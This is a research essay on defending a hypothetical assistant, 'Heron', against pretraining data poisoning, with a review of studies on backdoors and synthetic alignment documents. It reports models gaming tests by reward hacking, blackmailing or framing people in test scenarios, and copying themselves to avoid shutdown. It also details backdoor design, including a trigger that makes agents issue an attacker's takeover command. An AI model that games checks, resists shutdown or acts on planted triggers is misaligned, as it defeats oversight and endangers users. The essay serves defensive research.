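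Mentioning an unwanted habit, even to deny it, is risky. Baines and colleagues cite research by Mayne and colleagues in which models learned poorly from documents containing negations. A document stating that Heron does not switch to nautical miles at sea may do little more than link Heron with nautical miles. It is safer to state what the assistant does and why. For example, a document could describe a sailor asking for a distance and Heron giving it in kilometers because it uses that unit everywhere. If nobody has thought of a habit yet, the developer can't describe a situation that would tempt the assistant into it and must rely on the positive statement alone.

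**Genre.** Anthropic got the best results from documents that resemble ordinary web text and from open-ended discussions of the constitution, written like a student's essay on a national constitution. Adding stories to these documents helped, while the long stories in Tice's experiments did little by themselves. Anthropic's stories narrate the AI's reasoning as it handles criticism or a difficult conversation, so most of the text concerns its conduct. The company says it doesn't know whether that emphasis is necessary or whether any stories about kind AIs would work. A sensible mixture would be mostly short articles, with some stories in which the assistant's decisions drive the plot.

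Documents about the intended persona can describe Heron by name or AI assistants in general. Kutasov's team put Claude Sonnet 4 in a scenario where it could sabotage cancer research, and it misbehaved much more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training had tied good conduct partly to the name. After training on constitution documents, models gave different answers about what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and this gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can evidently learn a lot about Heron without fully identifying as Heron.

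Documents about AI in general avoid this problem, and they are the only option for a base model that will serve several products or has no name yet. Tice's documents were about AI in general, and they worked when the prompt told the model that it was an AI. The invented-token stories instead used a new name with no history on the web. When addressed by that name, the model chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model did, but its training data was also filtered, and filtering alone lowers that rate. Anthropic wrote documents both about Claude and about AIs in general. A developer worried about planted text should also write both kinds, since an attacker can write about either.

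### What "accurate" requires

When a developer writes the corpus, the assistant it describes doesn't exist yet, so a sentence such as "Heron gives distances in kilometers" is a prediction that the corpus is partly meant to make true. Some of the documents that Kutasov's team tried described what Anthropic wants Claude to be like, and others described what Claude tends to do. A statement of what the developer wants is true when it is written, whatever the training produces, while a claim about how the assistant behaves can turn out false. Anthropic did not report whether one wording changes behavior more than the other, so a developer who prefers to avoid false statements has no known reason to avoid describing what it wants.

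The rest of the document has to be true as well, because the model will learn from all of it. Anthropic tells the generating model not to invent facts about the world, to leave out dates and links, and never to attribute a remark to a person with credentials. Documents may criticize the constitution or treat it neutrally, so that the collection doesn't read like advertising. They may not show an AI model breaking the constitution, because the trained model might learn to do the same. The corpus therefore describes the intended persona accurately but leaves out the failures of earlier versions, which the model will still encounter in news reports and research papers.

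A developer can check the forecasts by testing the finished assistant in the situations the corpus describes. Where it behaves differently, the developer needs to change either the training or the document before using the same text to train the next model. Policy changes can also make documents inaccurate. If the company decides that Heron should follow each user's preferred unit, the old documents about kilometers become false and will work against the new policy just as planted ones would. The developer therefore has to date the corpus, keep it separate from the crawled text and regenerate the affected parts.

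*Alignment pretraining could backfire*, a LessWrong post, raises a different objection to generated text. Language models are good at recognizing who wrote something and why, and documents that nothing else on the web refers to should be easy to spot. The post speculates that a capable model that notices the fabrication could come to deeply distrust its makers, and that this would be hard to detect. No experiment has confirmed this so far, and the models in most of these studies are probably too weak to test it.

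A commenter on *Alignment pretraining could backfire* replies that the developer doesn't need to deceive the model. The documents can state openly that they are synthetic and meant to give the model a good starting point, and the commenter doubts that this would make them less effective. Slocum and colleagues' tests of disclaimers support that guess for plausible claims about the world. Nobody seems to have repeated the test with documents about the model's own character. It would be easy to add to any of the experiments here by putting the notice on half of the corpus.

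## Whether added descriptions outweigh a targeted poison

The simplest reason to expect accurate descriptions to outweigh a poison is that a developer can write far more text about Heron than an attacker can plant. Tice and colleagues added 5 billion tokens of positive documents in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining. A poison at 0.1% of the same training data would come to about 550 million tokens, so the accurate text would outnumber it 10 to 1. Against 250 documents of 1,000 tokens each, the ratio would be 22,000 to 1. The team reports paying about $500 to generate a billion tokens, and at that rate all 5.5 billion would cost about $2,750.

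These ratios would determine whether the added descriptions outweigh the poison if a model combined all its training data about Heron and followed whichever description was more common. They matter much less if the model learns separately what Heron does in each kind of situation.

### Which text competes with the poison

Souly's backdoors needed about the same number of poisoned documents regardless of the amount of clean text, so the ratio of poison to unrelated text matters little. Only text on the poison's own subject can contradict it. Tice's 5.5 billion tokens covered 2,671 scenarios, or about 2 million tokens each. If all 250 poisoned documents concerned one of those scenarios, there would be about 8 times as much accurate text as poison. A 0.1% poison devoted to one scenario would be about 270 times as large as the accurate text on it. If the poison named Heron's favorite yacht builder,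 the corpus would contain no text that contradicts it.

Text that addresses the relevant situations can also have more effect than a larger amount of text that doesn't. Tice's positive documents had their effect even though the web data contained about nine times as much ordinary discussion of AI, some 50 billion tokens by the team's filter. The documents were much closer to the choices in the test, and an attacker can write text that is just as targeted.

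Adding many descriptions may still be enough to outweigh a general poison, provided the developer has thought of its subject. If some pages state that Heron always uses nautical miles and others that it always uses kilometers, no single habit fits both, so training has to trade one off against the other. General descriptions of bad conduct may also have little effect. Tice's negative documents, at ten times the 0.1% dose, had only a small effect when they were spread throughout training, but a much larger one when they came late in training.

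A brief search found no published experiment that trained a model on both a deliberate descriptive poison and added accurate documents. None of Tice's four main models was trained on both positive and negative documents.

### A rule and its exception

A conditional poison covers a case that the developer's documents never mention, so a model's predictions can fit both the poison and those documents. Similarly, a thousand web pages that give a museum's opening hours don't outweigh one notice that it closes on Christmas Day, because a reader accepts both.

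The table shows which documents are relevant to Heron's behavior in three contexts. The general poison states that Heron always uses nautical miles, and the conditional poison states that Heron uses them when a user mentions a boat.

| Context | Added descriptions | General poison | Conditional poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question about a distance | Direct evidence, if the corpus covers units | Direct evidence | None, or it agrees with the added descriptions |
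| High-stakes scenario, such as a chance to avoid shutdown | Direct evidence | None, because it concerns only units | None |
| Distance question with the trigger present | Indirect evidence, by extension from ordinary questions | Direct evidence | Direct evidence, and the only text about this case |

Added documents affect situations they don't describe, as the held-out textbook scenarios showed. Without a poison, a model trained only on documents about ordinary questions would probably give a sailor kilometers too. But this is only a default, which the model need not follow once some documents describe the exception. In the bottom row, the added documents lose their 22,000-to-1 advantage, because there are 250 poisoned documents and no added ones.

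The added descriptions might even strengthen the exception. Clarke and colleagues, whose fine-tuned model answered in German only after they added clean data, explain the effect with a small regression model. It treats each training example as having up to two features, the task and the trigger, and asks which of them the model will link to the unwanted trait. The share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present is

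L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here nₚ is the number of poisoned examples and n_c is the number of clean ones. The similarity q runs from 0, for clean data unrelated to the poison, to 1, for clean data that differs only in lacking the trigger and the trait. The constants a and c represent the influence of the original model, which acts like extra training examples. The constant a is the number of these that show the task without the trait, and c is the number that show the trigger without the trait.

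Clarke's team chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30), or 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind shrinks the last term to 0.015 and raises L to 76%, while adding 100,000 unrelated examples leaves L at 3%. No amount of clean data can raise L above 1 / (1 + c/nₚ), which is 14% for 250 poisoned examples.

An experiment with images shows the same pattern. The team trained a small classifier on digits from 0 to 4 that carried a white patch in one corner and the false label 7, then tested it on other digits with the patch. The classifier labeled 9.8% of them as 7. After the team added 9,000 digits from 0 to 4 with no patch and correct labels, that share rose to 60.5%. Adding the same number of correctly labeled examples of the other digits lowered it to 6.2%.

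Documents in which Heron gives kilometers to motorists and hikers resemble the clean data that helped the poison, but it is uncertain whether they would also help a descriptive poison. In Clarke's experiments, the model had to infer what the trait went with. A page stating that Heron switches units when someone mentions a boat tells the model this directly, so contrasting examples may add little.

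By the equation, a developer could also counter the poison by adding text that contains the trigger without the trait, which directly increases c. Adding 5,000 such examples would lower the calculated ceiling for 250 poisoned ones from 14% to about 4%. But the developer would have to know that the trigger was a boat, or happen to write about boats.

### How deeply added descriptions take hold

Even when the added documents cover the right subject, the model may not retain what it learned from them. Researchers have tested this with emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad conduct makes it misbehave in unrelated situations. For example, a model fine-tuned on reckless financial advice may start recommending dictatorship. If documents can give a model a stable character, that character should limit how far the misbehavior spreads.

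In Tice's experiments, added descriptions did not outweigh a targeted poison. The team fine-tuned its four main models on three sets of conversations in which an assistant gave bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. A judge model scored their answers to general questions. All four models became broadly misaligned on all three sets, and none consistently did better than the others. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model pretrained on positive documents recommended absolute censorship.

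The three sets hold about 18,000 conversations, or about 6,000 each. Even at 500 tokens per conversation, a set would be only 3 million tokens, so the 5.5 billion tokens of positive documents would outnumber it by about 1,800 to 1. The comparison puts the documents at a disadvantage, because the fine-tuning came last, used the chat format and demonstrated the conduct directly. A web attacker usually can't arrange any of these conditions. Still, the comparison shows that a large volume of earlier text offers little protection against concentrated later training.

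In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) aimed their documents at a specific cause of misalignment, reward hacking. A model reward hacks when it passes a task's checks without doing the task, for instance by ending a program before its tests run. Models that learn to do this can become broadly misaligned. A known remedy, inoculation prompting, tells the model during training that such hacks are acceptable, so that it doesn't take them as a sign of bad character. Jose and Stastny tested whether training on documents beforehand could have the same effect.

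They generated about 56,000 documents, roughly 200 million tokens in total, that presented reward hacking as a way for developers to find flaws in their tests. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on these and an equal number of ordinary web documents. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, using a prompt that described two possible hacks. To measure misalignment, they averaged eight scores from an automated auditor and two from scenarios in which the model could blackmail or frame somebody.

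The documents had worked by every direct test. The model spoke well of reward hacking, defended that view when challenged, and approved of its own hacked answers. After reinforcement learning, however, it was more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. The four runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Inoculation prompting kept the scores close to those of models that never learned to hack.

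Part of the gap existed before reinforcement learning, because the documents alone raised the blackmail score from about 0 to about 0.9. When Jose and Stastny repeated the comparison without the blackmail measure, learning to hack raised the score of the model with documents from 0.298 to 0.432, but that of the original model only from 0.265 to 0.298. Mixing in more ordinary text, up to 99% of the total, didn't remove the misalignment that appeared before reinforcement learning. The documents may have strengthened the model's link between reward hacking and bad character by mentioning the subject so often.

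Jose and Stastny did steer the model with a second corpus of about 19,000 documents, which claimed that AIs that hack rewards tend to judge actions by their consequences. The original model didn't make this connection. After learning to hack, the model trained on these documents judged actions this way much more often. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents at this scale can create a new association but struggle to override an existing one. They tested only one model and one training environment, and a corpus of 200 million tokens is small by commercial standards.

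When a developer chooses what to defend, it matters whether the model's other training data already supports the poison. A claim about Heron's favorite yacht builder is new to the model whoever makes it, so neither the developer's documents nor the attacker's start with an advantage. A poison suggesting that Heron would resist shutdown builds on decades of fiction about machines that do, so the attacker only has to reinforce an existing association that the developer has to weaken.

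The effect of the documents also depends on whether later training agrees with them. Anthropic tested documents about a model's specification, followed by fine-tuning on examples of good conduct. With 41 million tokens of documents, the combination reduced misbehavior in agentic tests more than the fine-tuning alone, at every size of fine-tuning set from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. That fine-tuning agreed with the documents, whereas the later training in the two failures worked against them. Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations would rarely reinforce or counteract a conditional poison, because the trigger would seldom come up.

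### Stating that no trigger matters

A developer who can't guess the trigger could write documents stating that Heron behaves the same way in all circumstances. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of this in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. They invented a special mode for AI systems, marked by a new token, and trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on 300 million tokens of documents about it. After ordinary chat training, they fine-tuned the model to give harmful advice, using prompts that placed it in that mode, and then tested it without the token.

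In one version, the documents stated that the mode changes nothing and that the AI behaves equally well inside and outside it. This corpus and two harmless ones, about baking and the Golden Gate Bridge, lowered broad misalignment by about 13 points on average, less than documents about unsafe behavior did. When reinforcement learning taught the harmful advice instead, the behavior often spread beyond the mode with all three. So the assurance that an AI always behaves well helped no more than documents about baking, and it didn't reliably stop the behavior from spreading when training contradicted it. The experiment included no planted claim that the mode mattered, and it mainly tested behavior outside the mode, while a defender would care most about behavior inside it.

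Such statements could still be useful if they turned a hidden habit into a general one, though nobody has shown that this happens. A model that had learned that boats make no difference might respond to the poison by using nautical miles everywhere, and testers would notice as soon as they asked for a distance.

The attacker's best answer is to agree with the developer that Heron uses kilometers, but present the boat as the one exception. The developer's own corpus might then make the poison more credible, since Slocum's team found that models believed claims more readily when the documents were consistent with one another.

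### Describing poisoning attempts

The developer could also write documents explaining that outsiders plant false descriptions of Heron and that Heron doesn't act on them. The main corpora that O'Brien and colleagues built similarly describe bad conduct and attribute it to the special mode. The best mixture cut harmful advice outside the mode from 49% of answers to 21%, and broad misalignment from 41% to 17%.

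In a separate series of runs, the team varied the corpus from 10 million to 1.8 billion tokens. Misalignment was lowest at 300 million tokens, with 26% harmful advice and 19% broad misalignment, and rose to 38% and 26% at 1.8 billion. The team suspects that models learn the described misconduct more readily than the statement restricting it, so repetition eventually favors the misconduct. The misconduct also wasn't confined to prompts with the special token. Telling the model in plain English that it was in "quarantine mode", without the token, raised harmful advice from 21% to 51%.

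Documents about poisoning should therefore describe the tactic without repeating the planted claims. But the model can't tell from a general warning which claims are planted, and in Slocum's tests even warnings attached to the false documents did little against plausible claims. An attacker can also write the poison as a dull release note that looks nothing like an attack, or publish pages dismissing the developer's documents as marketing.

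### Covering more situations

The third reply is to describe Heron in as many situations as possible, including ones that involve boats. There is fairly good evidence that breadth helps. O'Brien's documents about rogue AIs and about misuse reduced harmful advice even though neither corpus focused on it. When reinforcement learning pushed models toward harmful advice only, the corpus that mixed all three kinds of unsafe conduct was the only one that worked in every run. The same method was ineffective in a 30-billion-parameter model and gave mixed results in a 550-billion-parameter one, so a developer can't assume that it will work in another model. OpenAI also found that positive documents had little benefit in tasks where the model used tools, which were very different from the stories it had read.

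Covering every condition becomes impractical when the attacker can combine them. Suppose the developer adds 2 million tokens of accurate descriptions for each of 2,671 conditions, the number of scenarios Tice's team had. An attacker can tie the poison to two conditions at once, such as a boat and a request for a table, and there are about 3.6 million such pairs. Covering every pair at 2 million tokens each would take about 7 trillion tokens, more than Olmo 3's entire pretraining. One document of average length per pair would take only about 2.6 billion tokens, but the pair the attacker chose would then have 250 poisoned documents and one accurate one.

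The developer also can't count on learning from the planted pages which conditions to cover. Hu and colleagues cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues showing that a trigger can work without appearing explicitly in the training data.

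## Relying on post-training to override the poison

A developer can't describe Heron in every condition an attacker might choose, so some planted habits will probably still be in the base model when post-training starts. Post-training works on the model's answers instead of on descriptions of it, so developers may hope it will override whatever the web pages claimed. In experiments, it has overridden some planted preferences but failed to override rules tied to a trigger.

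### What each stage changes

SFT trains the model on a question q with a good answer a by raising log p(a | q), the log-probability of that answer given the question. If the training set includes a question about the distance from Porto to Lisbon with an answer in kilometers, SFT makes nautical miles less likely for that question. The same parameters produce every answer, so the change carries over to similar questions, such as the distance from Madrid to Seville.

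For each of the two answers in a DPO pair, let d be the log-probability the model gives it now minus the log-probability the model gave it before DPO began. The loss is

−log σ(β(d₁ − d₂))

where d₁ belongs to the better answer and d₂ to the worse one. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss discourages the model from moving away from its starting point. Training widens the gap between two answers that somebody supplied. If neither answer contains the planted behavior, DPO puts no direct pressure on it.

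RL trains on answers the model writes itself, so it can correct behavior that nobody wrote down in advance, but only if the model shows that behavior during training and the score penalizes it. Hu and colleagues had their model write 16 answers to each of 200 command-line tasks and repeated this ten times, for about 32,000 scored answers. Their poisoned models almost never issued the attacker's command without the trigger, so RL had very little to penalize.

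All three stages change the model's behavior on the post-training prompts and similar ones. A belief about what Heron does when a user mentions a boat doesn't affect the loss on an answer about a road trip, so training on that answer doesn't push the model to drop it. A belief that Heron always uses nautical miles does affect that answer, and post-training will correct it if the answer is in the data.

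### Planted preferences

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to follow a pretraining poison through post-training. The team trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with 0.1% of the data poisoned. All the poison was chat transcripts, so these were demonstration poisons. Three of the four attacks used a trigger to make the model produce gibberish, repeat its private instructions or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and aimed to change the model's opinions in every conversation, for example about which of two printer makers is more reliable.

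Three of the attacks still had a measurable effect after SFT and DPO on clean data. The gibberish attack worked on up to 100% of prompts and persisted even when poison made up only 0.001% of the tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model with planted opinions still generated the claim that Texas is smaller than California. The attack meant to make the model comply with harmful requests failed. Zhang and colleagues note that this failure differs from the earlier result of Hubinger and colleagues, in which backdoors installed by fine-tuning outlasted safety training.

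The failed attack was also the only one that the post-training data directly countered, since that data included safe responses to harmful requests. None of it trained the model to handle a strange string after an ordinary request. The study didn't test whether this explains the difference, but the explanation fits the account of what each training stage can change.

A measurable effect can be anything from a slight lean to a complete takeover. Retention measures how much of a poison's effect survives, and is calculated as the effect after post-training divided by the effect in the base model. Each effect is the difference between a poisoned model and an unpoisoned one at the same stage, because models have leanings of their own.

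*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, which estimated how many planted comments reach the training data, also trained models on such comments. The comments favored one company over a rival in three pairs, such as Boeing over Airbus. The team trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, then ran SFT on clean chat and safety conversations. They measured the effect by comparing the probability of a sentence favoring the attacker's company with that of the same sentence with the names swapped. A model with no preference would score about 50%.

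In the smallest model, poison at 0.1% of tokens raised the score from 55.3% to 73.9%, an effect of 18.6 points. After SFT, the poisoned model scored 63.9% and the unpoisoned one 56.5%, which leaves 7.4 points of the effect, a retention of 40%. In the largest model, the effect fell from 19.0 points to 2.6, a retention of 14%.

| Parameters | Effect in the base model (points) | Effect after SFT (points) | Retention |
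|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

The base models absorbed the preference about equally well at every size, but SFT removed more of it from the larger models. The dose made little difference after SFT. With a hundredth as much poison, the largest base model showed an effect of 11.2 points instead of 19.0, but SFT reduced these effects to 2.3 and 2.6 points.

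These results are encouraging for a general poison, with some reservations. Graf and colleagues tested 20 held-out comparisons for each pair of companies, so a gap of two or three points could be chance, and the difference between 4% and 14% means little. Their poison for each pair was only 40 short texts, so at 0.1% of the largest model's 52 billion tokens, the model would have seen each text roughly 26,000 times. That much repetition may produce a shallower preference than varied writing would, since Berglund and colleagues found that paraphrases changed behavior where identical copies didn't.

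How much of the poison's effect survives SFT also depends on the poison's format. The version with no dialogue markers, which looks most like ordinary web prose, had an effect of 18.2 points in the largest base model and none after SFT (−0.3 points). In the smallest model, about half of its effect survived. The team tested each base model in the format of its own poison and each fine-tuned model in the chat format, so the measured loss combines the preference that SFT erased with the preference that did not carry over from web prose to chat.

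The texts also praised companies and did not describe an AI model. A page stating that Boeing is better than Airbus competes with a great deal of other writing about both, whereas the training data has nothing else about which yacht builder Heron recommends.

### Descriptions of how AIs behave

Tice and colleagues' study of added descriptions comes closer to a general descriptive poison, because its negative documents depict AIs choosing harmful actions. The team put all the base models through the same post-training. SFT used 2.15 million conversations, and DPO used about 270,000 pairs of answers. Both followed the published Olmo 3 recipe and included safety data.

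The table shows how often the finished models chose the misaligned action when the system prompt told them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Documents added to ordinary data | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios (held out) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| Negative, throughout training | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Negative, in midtraining only | 42.3% | 38.0% |
| Negative, in the final billion tokens | 42.6% | 38.1% |
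| Positive, throughout training | 9.3% | 7.1% |
| Positive, in midtraining only | 13.8% | 13.3% |
| Positive, in the final billion tokens | 9.4% | 8.7% |

The gap between 34% for the ordinary model and 9% for the model pretrained with positive documents about AI shows that pretraining text about AI can still matter after post-training on 2.15 million conversations. The gap was 35.5 points in the base models and 24.2 points after post-training, so about 68% of it remained. The 68% is approximate because the prompts for the base models said only that the model was an AI.

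When negative documents were spread throughout training, the base model was slightly worse than the ordinary one, but after post-training it was 12.6 points better, the opposite of what an attacker would want. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct makes that conduct easier for later training to target, as other researchers have found with toxic text. OpenAI offered a similar explanation when its negative documents helped about as much as its positive ones.

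The effect of late negative documents persisted through post-training. Models that trained on them only in midtraining or only in the final stage ended about 9 points worse than the ordinary model, retaining 39% and 32% of the effect respectively. The result for early documents isn't a reason for defenders to relax, because the benefit may depend on a long stretch of ordinary training afterward. Both late doses were very large, at about 500 million tokens. A web attacker would supply far less, so these results don't show that a small campaign would have an effect.

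Post-training also weakened the defense. The model trained on positive documents in the final stage chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time as a base model, but 15.2% of the time after post-training with no system prompt. The team attributes such losses to a mismatch between the Olmo 3 safety data, which mostly teaches models to refuse toxic or dangerous requests, and the test, which covers deception and power-seeking. Learning to refuse a request for hate speech may do little to teach a model not to copy itself elsewhere when it faces shutdown, and it may overwrite some of what the documents taught.

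After post-training, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34.9% of the time when it received only the question, and 41.0% of the time when the prompt added that it was an AI assistant. The same sentence hardly changed the rate for the model whose training data contained little text about AI (30.8% without it and 31.4% with it). This suggests that the ordinary model still associated being an AI with bad conduct, although the difference is only about two and a half times its standard error.

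Post-training had a much larger effect on broader traits, mostly removing the differences between the models on tests of manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. Pretraining documents may also matter less in models trained more thoroughly than Tice's, because the additional training may provide some of the benefit that the positive documents did. The Allen Institute's 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, with no added documents, chose the misaligned action 13.3% of the time under the helpful, honest and harmless prompt, compared with 33.5% for Tice's ordinary model. Olmo 3 had far more pretraining data, and its developers' full recipe includes an RL stage that Tice's team left out.

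### Whether the old behavior comes back

Developers often continue to fine-tune a finished assistant, for instance to improve its coding. If post-training had only hidden a poison, this extra training might uncover it. Tice and colleagues tested this by training their finished models on a further 1.86 million harmless conversations, about 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. Whatever their pretraining data, the models kept roughly the level of misalignment they had at the end of post-training.

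This result conflicts with a prediction the team set out to test. In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), Ji and colleagues describe a property they call elasticity. A pretrained model tends to keep its original distribution of behavior when developers try to align it, which they call resistance. If the model is then fine-tuned against the alignment, it returns toward that distribution, and does so faster the more deeply it was aligned. They call this rebound.

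The theory treats a language model as a compressor of its training data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) explains that pretraining data therefore influences the model far more than alignment data does, because there is so much more of it. It also reports that in Ji's experiments, rebound was stronger in larger models, which lost their alignment quickly at first and more slowly later.

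Elasticity pulls a model back toward all of its pretraining data, and a few thousand planted pages are a tiny part of that, so it doesn't automatically help an attacker. If the web as a whole portrays AI assistants as using kilometers, a model that reverts toward its pretraining data will use kilometers. The exception is a subject that only the attacker has written about, because the poison is then all the pretraining data on that subject.

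The two findings may also be compatible. Ji's rebound appears under fine-tuning that opposes the alignment, while Tice's extra training used harmless conversations that were unrelated to the alignment and didn't push the model toward its old behavior. The theory doesn't specify how small a push would cause a rebound. Neither study included a conditional poison, so neither shows whether further training would weaken one.

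### Rules tied to a trigger

The strongest evidence against relying on post-training comes from Hu and colleagues' study of command-line agents. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. Post-training used clean data and was fairly thorough for models of this size. SFT used about 135,000 examples, half of them about terminal use, plus 15,000 safe responses to user requests. DPO used about 9,400 preference pairs about safety, and RL followed.

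The team planted a rule that linked a trigger to a command that gives the attacker control of the user's machine. One trigger was a family of file paths that users might mention in a normal request. The other was a rare string that the attacker has to insert into something the agent reads. The table gives the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command, when poison made up 0.1% of tokens. Unpoisoned models never produced the command.

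| Poison and trigger | Parameters | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in prose, ordinary trigger | 0.6 billion | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Rule in prose, ordinary trigger | 1.7 billion | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| Rule in prose, ordinary trigger | 4 billion | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rule in prose, rare string | 4 billion | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| Demonstrations, ordinary trigger | 4 billion | 3.3% | 3.8% | 3.2% |

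DPO and RL made almost no difference to the strongest poison. From the end of SFT to the end of RL, the ordinary-trigger rule kept between 92% and 101% of its strength at all three model sizes. Retention is usually measured against the base model, but a base model that doesn't know the chat format rarely shows the behavior, so the model after SFT is a better reference point. The largest base models averaged 30.2%, with individual runs between 1.3% and 85.0%, and dividing the post-trained rate of 92.7% by 30.2% would give a retention of about 300%.

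After RL, the largest model issued the command in 50.9% of individual attempts with the ordinary trigger and 1.8% with the rare string. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance, about 44% of prompts would produce the command at least once in 32 attempts. Only 10.5% did, so the commands are concentrated in a minority of prompts. Testers looking for a weak conditional poison will therefore learn more from trying many different prompts than from repeating a few.

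The poison also worked on file paths that did not appear in the planted documents. In the largest model, the success rate after SFT was 92.0% on new paths and 92.2% on paths from the documents, so the model had learned a rule about a kind of path rather than a list of strings.

The team trained three runs with different random seeds for each row, and the results varied a lot. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger, the rate after RL ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. The average rate clearly increases with model size, but anyone testing a defense on one run per condition could mistake a lucky run for a working defense.

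### How much poison the rule needs

At 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, the poison came to about 500,000 short documents, far more than a typical web campaign could place. Hu and colleagues also ran smaller doses, each with one seed. In the largest model with the rare string, the command appeared on 20.0% of prompts at the full dose, 0.8% with 50,000 documents and 1.4% with 2,500. The last figure amounts to about 22 of 32,000 attempts. The effect is very small but real, because the same tasks without the trigger never produced the command.

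The poisoning failed completely in all five runs with 250 documents, the number that was enough for Souly's gibberish backdoor. One of these runs used the largest model with the ordinary trigger. The poisoning also failed completely in two runs that used smaller models, 2,500 documents and the ordinary trigger. The team didn't test the largest model with the ordinary trigger at any dose between 250 and 500,000 documents, the range a defender would most like to know about.

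The small runs don't show clearly whether the number of documents or their share of the data matters. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens reached 20.8%, while a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens reached only 0.8%. That could mean clean data dilutes this kind of poison. But the 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged only 4.0% over three runs with ten times as many documents, so the 20.8% may be due to chance.

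For a developer, the 92.7% is best read as what happens once a model has learned a planted rule. The low-dose runs suggest that learning the rule may take many more than 250 documents. Hu's team expects larger models to be at least as vulnerable, since the success rate rose with model size and showed no sign of leveling off. But nobody has trained a poisoned model anywhere near the size of a commercial one.

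### Whether those documents describe an AI

Hu's prose documents only partly fit the definition of a descriptive poison. The team writes that each one states the rule as though documenting expected model behavior. But the documents take forms such as release notes, runbooks and forum answers, and the example the team prints is a note about a routine infrastructure fix. The note presents the command as part of an installation step that a deployment script performs, and it contains nothing about an AI assistant.

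The agent apparently applied this supposed fact about computer systems when it had to choose a command. The claim is more like the false facts that Slocum and colleagues planted than a forum post about Heron's habits. For a true descriptive poison to work, the model must also recognize that the description is about itself. Kutasov and colleagues found that models can learn a great deal about Claude without applying it to themselves, so this requirement could make a poison much less effective.

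Post-training could also activate the poison. When SFT teaches the model that its name is Heron, it may connect the assistant to everything the base model has read about Heron, much as SFT in the agent study connected the planted rule to the chat format. The base model would then seem harmless, and the habit would appear only after post-training. No published experiment has planted a conditional description of a named assistant and followed it through SFT, DPO and RL.

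The command was also a fixed string. Hu and colleagues leave open whether a behavior that has to adapt to the situation, such as inserting a subtle flaw into whatever code the agent is editing, would last equally well. Steering customers toward a yacht builder in many different conversations requires that kind of adaptation, while switching to nautical miles is simple enough to resemble a fixed response.

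### Why size works in opposite directions

Larger models kept less of the poison in the study of planted comments, but acted on the poison more in the agent study. The likely explanation is that the planted comments taught a general preference, while the agent poison taught a conditional rule. A preference between companies can affect an ordinary conversation, so SFT has a chance to correct it, and a larger model may generalize better from the SFT examples. A rule about a trigger has no effect on conversations without the trigger, so SFT has less chance to correct it.

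Neither the trigger nor the prose format alone can explain why a poison survives post-training. Hu's demonstration poison used the same triggers and mostly disappeared, and the version of Graf's comments without dialogue markers disappeared completely in the largest model. Of the designs in these two studies, only a conditional rule stated in prose survived strongly.

Hu's team proposes that a statement teaches the model a belief, while a demonstration teaches it a pattern of response that ordinary chats easily overwrite. They also suggest that larger models are better at carrying a rare association through post-training. They tested neither idea. Their results support a slightly different version of the second, since DPO and RL preserved the ordinary-trigger rule about equally well at every model size, and the large differences between sizes were already present after SFT. Larger models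 may therefore be better at learning the rule from documents, or at applying it in the chat format, but no better at keeping it afterward. Berglund and colleagues likewise found that larger models were better at acting on descriptions.

Several other differences between the studies could contribute:

- **Amount of poison.** Hu's models all trained on the same amount of poison. Graf's larger models trained on more of it, because their corpora grew with the number of parameters. This makes the fading in Graf's study more striking.
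- **Variety.** Graf's poison repeated 40 texts, while Hu's consisted of many different documents.
- **Measurement.** Graf's team compared the probabilities of two written sentences. Hu's team counted a prompt if any of 32 attempts produced the command, which makes a weak effect look larger.
- **Competing text.** Clean models already have views about Boeing and Airbus, but they have no reason ever to issue the attacker's command.

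To separate these causes, one team would have to train the same set of models on general and conditional poisons, each written both as prose and as transcripts, and give every model the same post-training. Until then, Graf's results aren't enough to conclude that post-training would override a descriptive poison in a commercial model. That is plausible for general poisons, but there is evidence against it for conditional ones.

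### What post-training can add

Post-training works best when it covers the situations in which the poison would affect the model's behavior. This is practical for a general poison, because the developer can write conversations that show the intended behavior for the same dull facts, such as units and suppliers, that the added descriptions should cover. Writing 300 conversations for each of 500 such facts would produce 150,000, about the number of safety conversations that Tice and colleagues report including in their SFT data. DPO can use the same questions, with a kilometer answer preferred over a nautical-mile answer.

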